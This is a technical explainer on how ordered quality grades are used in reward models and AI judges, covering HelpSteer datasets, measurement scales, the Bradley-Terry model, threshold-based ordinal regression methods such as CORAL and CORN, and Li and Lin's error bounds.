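# Ordered quality grades in reward models and AI judges

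## What are ordered grades, and where do they enter the training and evaluation of AI systems?

An ordered grade is a label from a short list that runs from worse to better, such as 1 to 5 stars or "poor", "fair" and "good". Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect large numbers of these grades for their models' answers, from people and increasingly from other language models. They use the grades to train new models and to compare existing ones. Many training methods treat grades as plain numbers, or reduce them to wins and losses. Statisticians can instead split a grade into yes/no questions such as "is this better than a 3?", and they have proved theorems about how errors behave under this split. Whether those theorems help with AI systems depends on what the grades mean and how developers use them.

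### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. They add a final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word, then train the model on human or AI judgements. The finished model can score millions of responses without a person reading them.

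Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model as it is. The method draws N responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$ and returns the one with the highest reward $r$:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i} \; r(x, y_i)$$

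Choosing the highest-scoring of N responses needs no extra training, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N makes it easier to find a response that scores well only because the reward model has made a mistake.

Reward models also select training data. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) drew ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt for further training. *Poolwise* (2026) examines selection across prompts, where responses to different questions compete for selection.

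An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs, usually because a prompt instructs it to. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) write in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that AI judges are appealing because human judgement is expensive at scale and older automatic metrics capture the quality of open-ended text poorly. They also cite a recent analysis of papers on text generation, which found that fewer than 8 percent of the studies using an AI judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

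Judges often rank whole systems. On MT Bench, a test of 80 two-turn questions, a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the mean grade becomes the system's score. When Wang and colleagues replaced the usual GPT-4 judge with a newer version, scores fell by 0.8 points on average. The main systems they compared under the new judge scored between 7.96 and 8.28, a range smaller than that drop, so an MT Bench score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

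### Grades of one response, comparisons of two

Ordered labels come in two formats. A single-response grade rates one response on its own. A graded comparison records which of two responses is better and by how much. The HelpSteer datasets, which Nvidia released for training reward models, contain both.

HelpSteer2 holds 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines describe every grade in words. For helpfulness, 4 means extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request, 3 means mostly helpful with some room for improvement, 2 means partly helpful but missing the overall goal in some way, 1 means borderline unhelpful but still usable in a small way, and 0 means no use at all. In one worked example, the prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether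 it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets a 3.

Starting at 0 is only a convention. If K grades are numbered from 1 to K instead, HelpSteer2's 0 to 4 become 1 to 5, with K = 5. A higher grade on an ordered scale doesn't have to mean a better response. For example, a 4 for verbosity marks a long-winded response, which may be a bad one.

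*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added graded comparisons of the same response pairs. Annotators chose among six grades, where −3, −2 and −1 meant that response 1 was much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 and 3 meant that response 2 was slightly better, better or much better. A seventh option, coded −100, meant that neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie to keep annotators from staying neutral. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same format for 40,476 samples, which extend to programming, science and 13 languages other than English.

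Both comparison datasets still contain 0s. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded to the nearest whole number, so −1, −1 and 1 become 0. Such a 0 reflects disagreement between annotators, though a reader could easily think they all judged the responses equally good. Both teams excluded these pairs when they trained reward models.

Grades and pairwise comparisons carry overlapping information. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the comparison correlates at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness grades. But annotators still preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness grades, since a five-point scale gives many responses of unequal quality the same grade. Researchers disagree about which format trains the better reward model.

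### What the numbers on a scale mean

The usual vocabulary for scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified them by how far one can change the numbers without losing what they express. On a nominal scale, numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, so any one-to-one swap is allowed. The code −100 in the HelpSteer comparisons is nominal, so averaging it with a 2 would be meaningless. On an ordinal scale, the order has meaning, so any relabelling that keeps the order is allowed. Stevens's classic example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, differences have meaning too, as with degrees Celsius, so one may only shift all the numbers or multiply them by a positive constant. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero.

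Quality grades are ordinal by construction. Treating grades 1 to 5 as numbers assumes that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. In the terms used in the HelpSteer2 guidelines, going from useless to barely usable would be worth as much as going from mostly helpful to extremely helpful. The two steps may be equal, but the guidelines give no reason to think so.

The assumption can affect which response wins. Suppose three raters give one response the grades 4, 4 and 4 and another the grades 3, 3 and 5. The means are 4 and 3.67, so the first response wins. If the top grade is numbered 8 instead of 5, the raters' opinions and the order of the grades stay the same, but the means become 4 and 4.67, so the second response wins. The medians are 4 and 3 under both numberings.

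Developers routinely treat the steps between grades as equal. An MT Bench score, for example, is a mean of grades. Wang and colleagues call the HelpSteer2 labels "ordinal scores" when they choose a statistic for agreement between annotators, yet they train their reward model with squared error, which penalizes a one-grade miss equally anywhere on the scale. For reinforcement learning, they then combine the predicted grades into one reward, with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence. This sum requires equal steps within each attribute and a fixed trade-off between attributes.

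Researchers have long disputed how much harm it does to treat ordered grades as numbers. Stevens held that means of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps between grades are unequal, but he granted that they often lead to fruitful results and saw little point in outlawing them. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated experiments that compare two systems using human ratings of generated text. They analysed the same data in two ways, once with the grades as numbers and once with a model in which each grade covers a range of a hidden continuous quality. The second analysis detected real differences more often, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the first did with 100. The size of that advantage deserves some caution, because Howcroft and Rieser generated their data from the same kind of model that the second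 analysis used. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that an analyst who treats the grades as numbers cannot reliably tell from that analysis that something has gone wrong.

Annotators may interpret the same ordered labels differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better" or "much better", while those from another vendor, who handled the multilingual samples, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. The numbering of a scale also affects AI judges. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points higher than people did, even though this scale differs from a 1 to 7 scale only by a shift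 of 4. This is probably because judges treat 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range.

### From comparisons to rewards

A plain pairwise preference, with no degree attached, contains no number at all. Most reward models get from such preferences to a score by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, state it in its usual form for language models. The probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, given the prompt $x$, is

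$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for a pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

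The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so a developer could add any constant to all the rewards for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, without changing any predicted preference. As Wang and colleagues point out in their HelpSteer2 paper, a response with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 on another. This is a problem for selecting responses across prompts, but not for best-of-N sampling, which compares responses to the same prompt.

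The differences may also fail to measure how much better one response is than another, because the Bradley–Terry model infers them from how often people agree on which is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine removing an obvious spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly 100 percent of people would prefer the improved response in each case, so the model assigns both improvements equal importance.

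Papers in this area use "ordinal" in different ways. Whitfill and Slocum use it for plain pairwise choices, and use "cardinal" for numbers that express how much better something is. They do not count simple rating scales as properly cardinal, since a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than a 5, and they instead ask people how much they would pay for an improvement. Afsharrad and colleagues use "ordinal" for graded comparisons, and the HelpSteer2-Preference paper uses it for grades of single responses. From here on, this report uses "ordinal" for both kinds of ordered grades when their spacing is unknown, and "pairwise preferences" for plain choices between two responses.

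### One response, five possible grades

Raters rarely agree entirely, so a response has a distribution of grades. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5, a randomly chosen rater might give a hypothetical response A a 1 with probability 0.05, a 2 with probability 0.10, a 3 with probability 0.20, a 4 with probability 0.40 and a 5 with probability 0.25. An AI judge can supply the same kind of distribution through the probabilities it assigns to the digits it could answer with.

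The most probable grade and the median grade of response A are both 4, and the mean is 3.70. *Poolwise* scores open AI judges by such a mean, or expected grade, which separates responses that would tie on whole-number grades. Using the mean again assumes equal steps between grades. If the top grade is written as 8, the mean of response A rises to 4.45, but its median stays at 4.

What a grader should report about response A depends on how the result will be used. A developer who discards every response below a 4 needs accurate grades, while best-of-N sampling needs only the right order of the responses to a prompt. A grader can provide either one without the other. If it marks every response exactly one grade too low, all the grades are wrong but the best response still ranks first. A grader that correctly gives a 4 to both response A and a slightly better response doesn't show which one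 to choose.

Reinforcement learning needs rewards whose differences are meaningful, as well as their order. Training trades gains on some prompts against losses on others, so a difference of 5 has to be worth five times as much as a difference of 1, as Whitfill and Slocum explain. A reward model that scores three responses 1, 2 and 100 may rank them correctly, but training on those scores would strongly favor responses like the third, almost regardless of how much quality fell elsewhere.

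## Can a grade be split into yes/no questions about thresholds?

Every grade on a scale from 1 to K corresponds to one list of K−1 yes/no answers. With five grades, the threshold questions are whether the response is better than a 1, better than a 2, better than a 3 and better than a 4. A response with grade 4 gets yes, yes, yes, no. Counting the yeses and adding 1 gives back the grade, so the split loses no information.

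Researchers usually write yes as 1 and no as 0, so a grade becomes a code of ones followed by zeros. *A neural network approach to ordinal regression* (2007) used these codes as the targets for a neural network. *Ordinal Regression as Structured Classification* (Twomey, Poyiadzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the codes for any two grades differ in as many places as the grades are apart. On a scale with seven grades, for example, a 3 is (1,1,0,0,0,0) and a 5 is (1,1,1,1,0,0), which differ in two places. A grader's absolute error therefore equals the number of threshold questions it got wrong. The known bounds on the final error start from this equality.

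Four yes/no answers can form 16 patterns, but only five correspond to grades. The pattern yes, no, yes, no does not, because it would mean that a response is better than a 3 but not better than a 2. Much of the research on threshold questions is about ruling out such patterns.

### From threshold probabilities to grades and back

When raters disagree, each threshold question has a probability of yes. Response A received the grades 1 to 5 with probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. A randomly chosen rater therefore gives it more than a 1 with probability 0.95, more than a 2 with probability 0.85, more than a 3 with probability 0.65, and more than a 4 with probability 0.25. Writing $g$ for the grade, subtraction recovers the original distribution:

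$$P(g = k) = P(g > k-1) - P(g > k), \qquad P(g > 0) = 1, \quad P(g > K) = 0$$

For example, the probability of a 4 is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, and the probability of a 1 is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

The mean needs no subtraction. A grade is 1 plus the number of yeses, and the average number of yeses is the sum of their probabilities:

$$E[g] = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} P(g > k)$$

For response A, the mean grade is 1 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.65 + 0.25 = 3.70, the same as before. Three of the four probabilities exceed 0.5, so the median grade is 1 + 3 = 4.

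Renumbering the top grade from 5 to 8 doesn't change any of the four threshold probabilities. It only changes the weight of the last one in the sum, from 1 to 4. Adding the probabilities with equal weights assumes equal steps between grades, but a developer who only wants to know whether a response reaches a particular grade doesn't need this assumption.

### Other ways to split a scale

A grade can also be split one-against-the-rest, where question k is whether the grade is exactly k, so five grades need five questions. This split discards the order, because the answers for grades 4 and 5 differ on two questions, and so do the answers for 1 and 5. It also makes the middle grades awkward to learn. The responses that are not a 3, for example, include both better and worse ones, so no single cut on a quality score separates them from the 3s.

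A neighbouring-grade split compares each grade only with the next one. Question k is whether the grade is k+1, given that it is either k or k+1. For response A, the probabilities of yes are 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.38. These also determine the full distribution, and they are always consistent, because any four numbers strictly between 0 and 1 give valid grade probabilities. The drawback is that the classifier separating 4s from 5s is trained only on responses with those two grades but must be applied to every new response, including bad ones. The chance that response A gets more than a 3 also depends on all four answers, whereas the threshold split gives it directly.

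### Separate classifiers can contradict one another

Frank and Hall (2001), in *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification*, turned the threshold split into a training method for any classifier that outputs probabilities. They make K−1 copies of the training data, label copy k with the answers to threshold question k, and train a separate classifier on each copy. To grade a new example, they run all K−1 classifiers on it and use a formula to combine the outputs into a probability for each grade.

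Frank and Hall tested the method with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on 29 datasets whose numeric targets they cut into three, five or ten ordered bins of roughly equal size. With five bins, the threshold split was significantly more accurate than ordinary C4.5 on 17 datasets and significantly less accurate on one. Its lead over one-against-the-rest grew with the number of grades, from 10 significant wins and 7 losses with three bins to 25 wins and 2 losses with ten. The targets were measurements such as house and car prices, so the results show that order is useful to a decision tree but provide little evidence about grades on which raters disagree.

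Because each classifier learns separately, their probabilities can be inconsistent. Suppose the four classifiers give a response probabilities of 0.95, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.25 of exceeding grades 1 to 4. Subtraction then gives grades 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.50, −0.15, 0.35 and 0.25. These add up to 1, but grade 3 has a negative probability because the classifiers' estimates make the response more likely to exceed 3 than to exceed 2. The usual ways of choosing a grade also disagree. Two of the four outputs exceed 0.5, so counting yeses gives a 3, the grade with the negative probability, while taking the most probable grade gives a 2.

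As Twomey and colleagues note, subtraction may require clipping and rescaling. Setting the −0.15 to zero and dividing the rest by their sum gives 0.04, 0.43, 0, 0.30 and 0.22. These are valid probabilities up to rounding, but we can't tell from them which classifier was wrong.

Frank and Hall avoid negative values by multiplying instead of subtracting. For a middle grade k, they multiply the probability of exceeding k−1 by the probability of not exceeding k. In the example above, the five results add up to 1.45 rather than 1. The formula treats the two answers as independent, but a response that exceeds k must also exceed k−1. The method can therefore go wrong even when every classifier's probability is exactly right. For example, if raters are divided on a three-grade scale and the true probabilities are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, the product for the middle grade is 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.42,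 so the method chooses the least likely grade.

### One score and ordered cut points

A threshold model prevents these contradictions by computing one score $s$ for each response and comparing it with ordered cut points $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \dots < \theta_{K-1}$. The best-known version, the ordered logit, assumes that a rater perceives the score plus some random noise and gives a grade above k whenever the total exceeds the k-th cut point. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, then

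$$P(g \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - s), \qquad P(g > k) = \sigma(s - \theta_k)$$

The second formula looks like the Bradley–Terry model, with a fixed cut point in place of the other response's reward. Subtraction again gives the probability of a single grade, $\sigma(\theta_k - s) - \sigma(\theta_{k-1} - s)$, with the outermost cut points at minus and plus infinity.

With cut points at 0, 1.21, 2.33 and 4.04, a score of 2.94 reproduces the probabilities of response A. Raising the score by 1 raises them from 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.25 to 0.98, 0.94, 0.83 and 0.48, and the mean grade rises from 3.70 to 4.23. The probabilities rise by different amounts, but the odds of yes against no are multiplied by about 2.72 at every threshold. This is why statisticians also call the ordered logit the proportional odds model. It dates from a 1980 paper by Peter McCullagh.

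The answers are monotone because $s - \theta_k$ decreases as k rises and σ is increasing. This holds for every response, including ones unlike anything in the training data, as long as the cut points are in order. Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025), in *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, build this order into their neural network, OrderedLogitNN. They fix the first cut point at 0 and get each later one by adding a positive amount, the exponential of a free number, to the previous one. Fixing the first cut point doesn't restrict the model, since adding a constant to the scores and to all the cut points leaves every difference $s - \theta_k$ the same.

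The cut points do not have to be evenly spaced. In the example they are 1.21, 1.12 and 1.71 apart, and in practice the model estimates the distances from the data. This avoids squared error's assumption of equal steps. But the distances only measure how far the score has to rise to reach the next grade, relative to the noise in the raters' grades. They don't measure how much more a 5 is worth to a user than a 4.

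### OR-NN, CORAL and CORN

A single neural network can answer all the threshold questions at once. In 2016 Niu and colleagues built such a network to estimate age from photographs of faces, treating each year of age as a grade. Later papers call the method OR-NN or OR-CNN. The network's K−1 outputs share every layer except the last, where each has its own weights and bias (a constant added to the output). The predicted grade is 1 plus the number of outputs above 0.5. OR-NN doesn't guarantee monotone answers. Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019) point out in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* that it could classify a person as both over 30 and under 20. Niu and colleagues knew of the problem but expected a solution to make training much more complex.

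Cao and colleagues' solution, CORAL, gives all the outputs the same weights and lets only the biases differ:

$$P(g > k) = \sigma(s + b_k)$$

This is a threshold model in which each bias is a cut point with its sign reversed. An example with one feature $x$ shows why the thresholds should share the same weights. Suppose the probability of exceeding grade 1 is $\sigma(x)$ and the probability of exceeding grade 2 is $\sigma(2x - 1)$. The two curves cross at $x = 1$, and at $x = 2$ they give 0.88 and 0.95. This is a contradiction, because anything that exceeds grade 2 also exceeds grade 1. Curves with equal weights never cross, because they are shifted copies of each other.

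Cao and colleagues prove that CORAL's biases are in order wherever the training loss is at its minimum, although the method doesn't force them to be. Suppose two neighbouring biases were in the wrong order, and consider replacing either one with the other. For training examples above both thresholds, or below both, the effects of the two replacements cancel out once each is divided by the weight of its question in the loss. For examples whose grade lies between the thresholds, both replacements reduce the loss. At least one replacement therefore reduces the total loss, so the wrong order can't be optimal. The proof covers only the minimum, so a network that stops training early could still have biases out of order.

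CORN, which Shi, Cao and Raschka (2021) introduced in *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities*, keeps separate weights for each output and changes what the outputs mean. Output k estimates the probability that a response exceeds grade k, given that it exceeds grade k−1. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the threshold probabilities:

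$$P(g > k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(g > j \mid g > j-1)$$

For response A, the conditional probabilities are 0.95, 0.89, 0.76 and 0.38. Their running products are 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.25, apart from small rounding errors. Since no factor can exceed 1, the products can never rise, so CORN's answers are monotone for any weights and at any point in training. *Universally Rank Consistent Ordinal Regression in Neural Networks* (2021) introduced CONDOR, a close relative of CORN. According to *Application of machine learning to monster level prediction in tabletop RPG game* (2026), CONDOR multiplies the same conditional probabilities and gives the same guarantee whatever network comes before the last layer.

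Monotone answers can still be wrong. CORN learns the conditional probabilities by training output k only on examples with a grade above k−1. If every output is trained on all the examples instead, each one estimates a threshold probability directly, and multiplying them gives wrong probabilities. For response A the products would be 0.95, 0.81, 0.52 and 0.13, which are monotone but mostly too low. When Shi and colleagues trained CORN this way, the mean absolute error rose from 0.43 to 0.68 grades on ratings of how beautiful photographs are. The error also rose on two other datasets, but fell slightly on a fourth.

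The restriction has its own drawbacks. The output for the highest threshold learns only from examples with the top two grades, and any error in an early output carries over into all the later products.

Shi and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of face photographs, MORPH-2 and AFAD, and on Fireman, a table of numeric data with 16 grades. They included a standard classifier, which outputs a probability for each grade and ignores the order of the grades in training.

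| Method | Last layer | Monotone answers? | Error on MORPH-2 | Error on AFAD | Error on Fireman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | One probability per grade | Always | 3.73 | 3.28 | 0.80 |
| OR-NN | One output per threshold, separate weights | Not guaranteed | 3.13 | 2.85 | 0.76 |
| CORAL | One score, separate biases | At the minimum of the training loss | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.82 |
| CORN | Conditional probabilities, separate weights | Always | 2.98 | 2.81 | 0.76 |

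The errors are mean absolute errors, in years for the photographs and in grades for Fireman. The ordinary classifier also gives monotone answers, because its grade probabilities are never negative, but it has the largest errors on both sets of photographs. OR-NN doesn't guarantee monotone answers, but its errors are smaller than the classifier's on every dataset. The guarantee therefore can't be the main reason the threshold methods do well here. The order in their training targets seems a better explanation.

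CORAL and OR-NN differ mainly in whether the outputs share weights. Sharing helped on MORPH-2 and hurt on the other two datasets. Ages are evenly spaced, so these datasets don't test how the methods handle grades with unknown spacing.

Thuy and colleagues ran a comparison closer to reward modelling, training the language model BERT to predict the difficulty of exam questions from their text. The questions were science questions for seven school grades. Their error measure adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probability and the true answer at each threshold, and weights every difficulty level equally. OrderedLogitNN had the lowest error, at 0.674. OR-NN and CORN scored 0.722 and 0.725, no better than an ordinary classifier at 0.720. CORAL had the highest error of the trained methods that output probabilities, at 0.963.

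Thuy and colleagues suspect that CORAL suffers from its shared weights, but OrderedLogitNN also computes a single score and it ranked first. CORAL predicted only the lowest and highest school grades, which looks more like failed training than an overly simple model. For OrderedLogitNN, they spread out the cut points before training and gave them a learning rate 100 times higher than the rest of the network. These choices may explain much of the difference between the two models.

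### What a single score assumes

A threshold model uses the same features, with the same weights, to separate every pair of neighbouring grades, so whatever moves a response from 1 to 2 must also move it from 4 to 5. Many quality scales probably don't work this way. For example, a scale's low grades might depend on safety and its high grades on style. Response C is safe but clumsy, and it exceeds a 1 with probability 0.99 and a 4 with probability 0.05. Response D is elegant but contains a slightly risky suggestion, and its probabilities are 0.80 and 0.50. Because C is more likely than D to exceed a 1, a threshold model must give C the higher score. C would then also have to be more likely to exceed a 4, which it isn't, so no scores and cut points can fit both responses.

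The same problem arises when raters are divided. If 40 percent of raters give a response a 1 and 60 percent give it a 5, its grade exceeds each threshold with probability 0.60. That is less than response A's 0.95 at the first threshold and more than its 0.25 at the last. A threshold model with fixed cut points can't represent the difference between a divisive response and a decent one, because its single score for each response doesn't capture how much raters disagree.

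Using the same weights at every threshold may be a problem if different thresholds depend on different qualities. In HelpSteer2's guidelines, the lowest boundary for helpfulness depends on whether a response has any use at all, while the highest can depend on wording alone. Similarly, Cao and colleagues write that faces change mainly in shape during childhood and mainly in skin texture during adulthood, yet CORAL uses the same weights at every age. Their experiments barely test whether shared weights can handle this change, since the youngest people in the three datasets are 14 to 16.

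A deep network makes the assumption less restrictive because the weights are shared only in the last layer. The layers below can compute a score in which style has no effect unless the response is safe. If raters always agreed, a score equal to the grade would fit perfectly. The remaining problem is responses like D, whose grades are uncertain for one reason at the bottom of the scale and for another at the top.

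### Testing and relaxing the assumption

The standard check is to fit a separate model to each threshold question, using the same features, and compare the weights. If the single-score model is right, the weights should agree up to sampling error. The Brant test is a formal version of this comparison. With tens of thousands of grades, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so the size of the differences is more informative than the test result.

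For a reward model, a more practical check is to train two versions that differ only in whether the last layer shares its weights across thresholds, and compare their errors on new responses at each threshold. If separate weights help mainly at the lowest or the highest threshold, the scale probably measures different things at its two ends. Researchers can also look for pairs like C and D, but they need many raters per response to do so. Three annotators, the minimum in HelpSteer2, are too few to estimate a probability of 0.05.

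The smallest change is to let the weights of only some features, such as those related to safety, differ between thresholds. Statisticians call this a partial proportional odds model. OR-NN and CORN let all the weights differ, but only CORN guarantees monotone answers. Twomey and colleagues also use separate weights for each threshold, because a feature may matter more at one end of the scale than at the other. They add learned links between neighbouring answers and train everything together, which can make contradictory patterns unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Developers can also collect separate grades for safety and style instead of a single grade.

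Without a single score, best-of-N sampling can still rank responses by their mean grade, but this brings back the assumption of equal steps.

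## How do mistakes on single thresholds affect the final grade?

When a grader counts yes answers, each wrong yes raises the grade by one and each wrong no lowers it by one, so the grade can't be off by more than the number of mistakes. Li and Lin (2006) proved this in *Ordinal Regression by Extended Binary Classification*, with a theorem that also covers cases where some wrong grades are worse than others. Frank and Hall's method uses the same threshold questions, but Li and Lin note that its way of combining the answers makes the final error hard to analyse.

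### The cost of a wrong grade

Li and Lin start from a cost matrix $C$, a table in which $C(y,k)$ is the cost of giving grade $k$ to a response whose true grade is $y$. The right grade costs nothing. They assume that the cost never falls as the predicted grade moves further from the true one, and they call such a row of the table V-shaped. A row is also convex if its slope never decreases from left to right:

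$$C(y,k+1) - C(y,k) \;\ge\; C(y,k) - C(y,k-1)$$

In a convex row, each further step away from the true grade costs at least as much as the step before.

Developers can choose the penalties to suit their product. Lin's talk *From Ordinal Ranking to Binary Classification* (2009) gives the example of a film recommendation system that loses customers' loyalty when it misjudges their taste. For a viewer who would give a film a 2, Lin suggests penalties of 1, 0, 2, 10 and 15 for predicting grades 1 to 5, so overrating the film is much worse than underrating it. The table compares these penalties with three standard sets, all for a true grade of 2.

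| Cost | Predicting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Weights of questions 1 to 4 | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (any wrong grade costs 1) | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Absolute error | 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| Squared error | 1, 0, 1, 4, 9 | 1, 1, 3, 5 | Yes |
| Film recommendation | 1, 0, 2, 10, 15 | 1, 2, 8, 5 | No |

The film costs aren't convex because going from 3 to 4 adds 8, while going from 4 to 5 adds only 5.

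The same grader can look good under one loss and bad under another. A reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues trained on graded comparisons predicted the exact label only 29.7 percent of the time, so its average 0–1 loss was about 0.70. But its mean absolute error was 1.06, so its predictions were on average only about one step from the right label.

### Turning costs into weights

The weights in the table measure how much a mistake on each threshold question matters. The weight of question $k$ is the change in cost between predicting $k$ and predicting $k+1$:

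$$w_k = |\,C(y,k) - C(y,k+1)\,|$$

Under absolute error, all questions have the same weight. Under squared error, when the true grade is 2, a mistake on question 4 counts five times as much as a mistake on question 1. Under 0–1 cost, only the questions next to the true grade have any weight.

To train a grader, Li and Lin turn each graded response into K−1 yes/no examples, one for each threshold question, and attach these weights. They train one classifier on all the examples, giving it the response and the number $k$ as input. For a new response, the classifier answers all K−1 questions, and the predicted grade $\hat g$ is again 1 plus the number of yeses.

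Any yes/no classification method that can use weighted examples will work. Li and Lin tried decision trees, boosting (which combines many simple classifiers) and support vector machines, which look for a boundary that separates the two classes by a wide margin.

The choice of weights can affect results. Chu and Keerthi designed two support vector methods for ordered grades and found that one did better on 0–1 cost and the other on absolute error. Li and Lin later explained this by showing that each method corresponds to the weights for the cost on which it did better.

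### The bound and its proof

The theorem limits the cost of the predicted grade to the total weight of the wrong answers:

$$C(y,\hat g) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} w_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } k \text{ is wrong}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The bound holds if the answers are monotone or if the row of costs is convex.

When the answers are monotone, meaning that no yes follows a no, the loss for the final grade equals the total weight of the wrong answers. Suppose the true grade is 2 and the answers are yes, yes, yes, no, which give a 4. The answers to questions 2 and 3 are wrong, because those thresholds lie between the true grade and the predicted one. Their weights are the increases in loss when the prediction goes from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Since predicting a 2 has zero loss, these increases add up to the full loss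 for predicting a 4. Under squared error, this is 1 + 3 = 4.

If the answers contradict one another, the proof needs convexity. Let $d_k = C(y,k+1) - C(y,k)$ be the change in cost from predicting $k$ to predicting $k+1$, and let $a_k$ be 1 if answer $k$ is yes and 0 if it is no. Answering no to everything gives a 1, and the wrong answers then have a total weight of $C(y,1)$. Changing answer $k$ to yes changes this total by $d_k$. Below the true grade, the change removes a mistake and $d_k$ is negative or zero. From the true grade upwards, it adds a mistake and $d_k$ is positive or zero. Therefore

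$$\text{total weight of wrong answers} = C(y,1) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} d_k a_k, \qquad C(y,\hat g) = C(y,1) + \sum_{k=1}^{\hat g - 1} d_k$$

Both sums have the same number of terms, one for each yes. The sum for the cost uses the lowest thresholds, which have the smallest values of $d_k$ in a convex row, so the cost can't exceed the weight of the wrong answers.

The bound also holds on average over many responses. Under absolute error, the expected error is at most the sum of the error rates $e_k$ on the K−1 questions, or K−1 times their average $\bar e$:

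$$E\,|\hat g - y| \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} e_k = (K-1)\,\bar e$$

Five grades have four thresholds between them, so if the average error rate per threshold is 0.10, the expected error is at most 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 grades. With ten grades and the same error rate, the maximum expected error is 0.9 grades. Both maximums are a tenth of the distance between the lowest and highest grades.

The absolute error of any whole-number grade equals its number of wrong threshold answers, so we can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the rate of threshold mistakes from the grade error. Li and Lin tested their support vector version on eight datasets with ten grades each and got mean absolute errors between 0.565 and 1.404. Ten grades have nine thresholds, so their version placed examples on the wrong side of a threshold between 6 and 16 percent of the time.

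The same evaluation works for AI judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested judge designs on a 1 to 7 scale and found that 97 percent had a mean absolute error above 0.5 points when rating toxicity, but only 3 percent did when rating sentiment. If both the judge and the human reference use whole-number grades, a mean absolute error of 0.5 points means that one in twelve threshold answers is wrong.

### Counting yeses or stopping at the first no

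A grader could also go through the questions in order and stop at the first no. This gives the same grade as counting when the answers are monotone, but can give a very different grade when they contradict each other.

Suppose a response has a true grade of 5 and the threshold answers are no, yes, yes, yes, so only the first is wrong. Counting gives a 4, which is off by one, while stopping at the first no gives a 1, which is off by four. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.10, independently of the others, the expected error for a true 5 is 0.40 grades with counting and 0.90 grades with stopping.

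Stopping is sometimes more accurate than counting. If the true grade is 1, stopping gives the right grade from the same four answers, while counting gives a 4. But three of the answers are now wrong, so the error from counting is still within the bound. Lin recommends counting because it is simpler to analyse and more robust to mistakes. Developers who put the questions to an AI judge one at a time may want to stop at the first no to save computation, but stopping is only safe if the judge's answers are monotone.

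### Where the bound fails

The bound can fail if the answers are contradictory and the costs aren't convex. Under 0–1 cost, a true grade of 3 gives the four questions weights of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the classifier answers no, yes, no, no. Its only mistake is on question 1, which has no weight, so the total weight of its mistakes is 0, a perfect score. But with only one yes, the final grade is 2, which costs 1.

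The film penalties can also break the bound. If the true grade is 2, the answers yes, yes, no, yes contain two mistakes, with weights 2 and 5, for a total of 7. Counting the yes answers and adding one gives a grade of 4, and the penalty for that grade is 10, which is more than 7.

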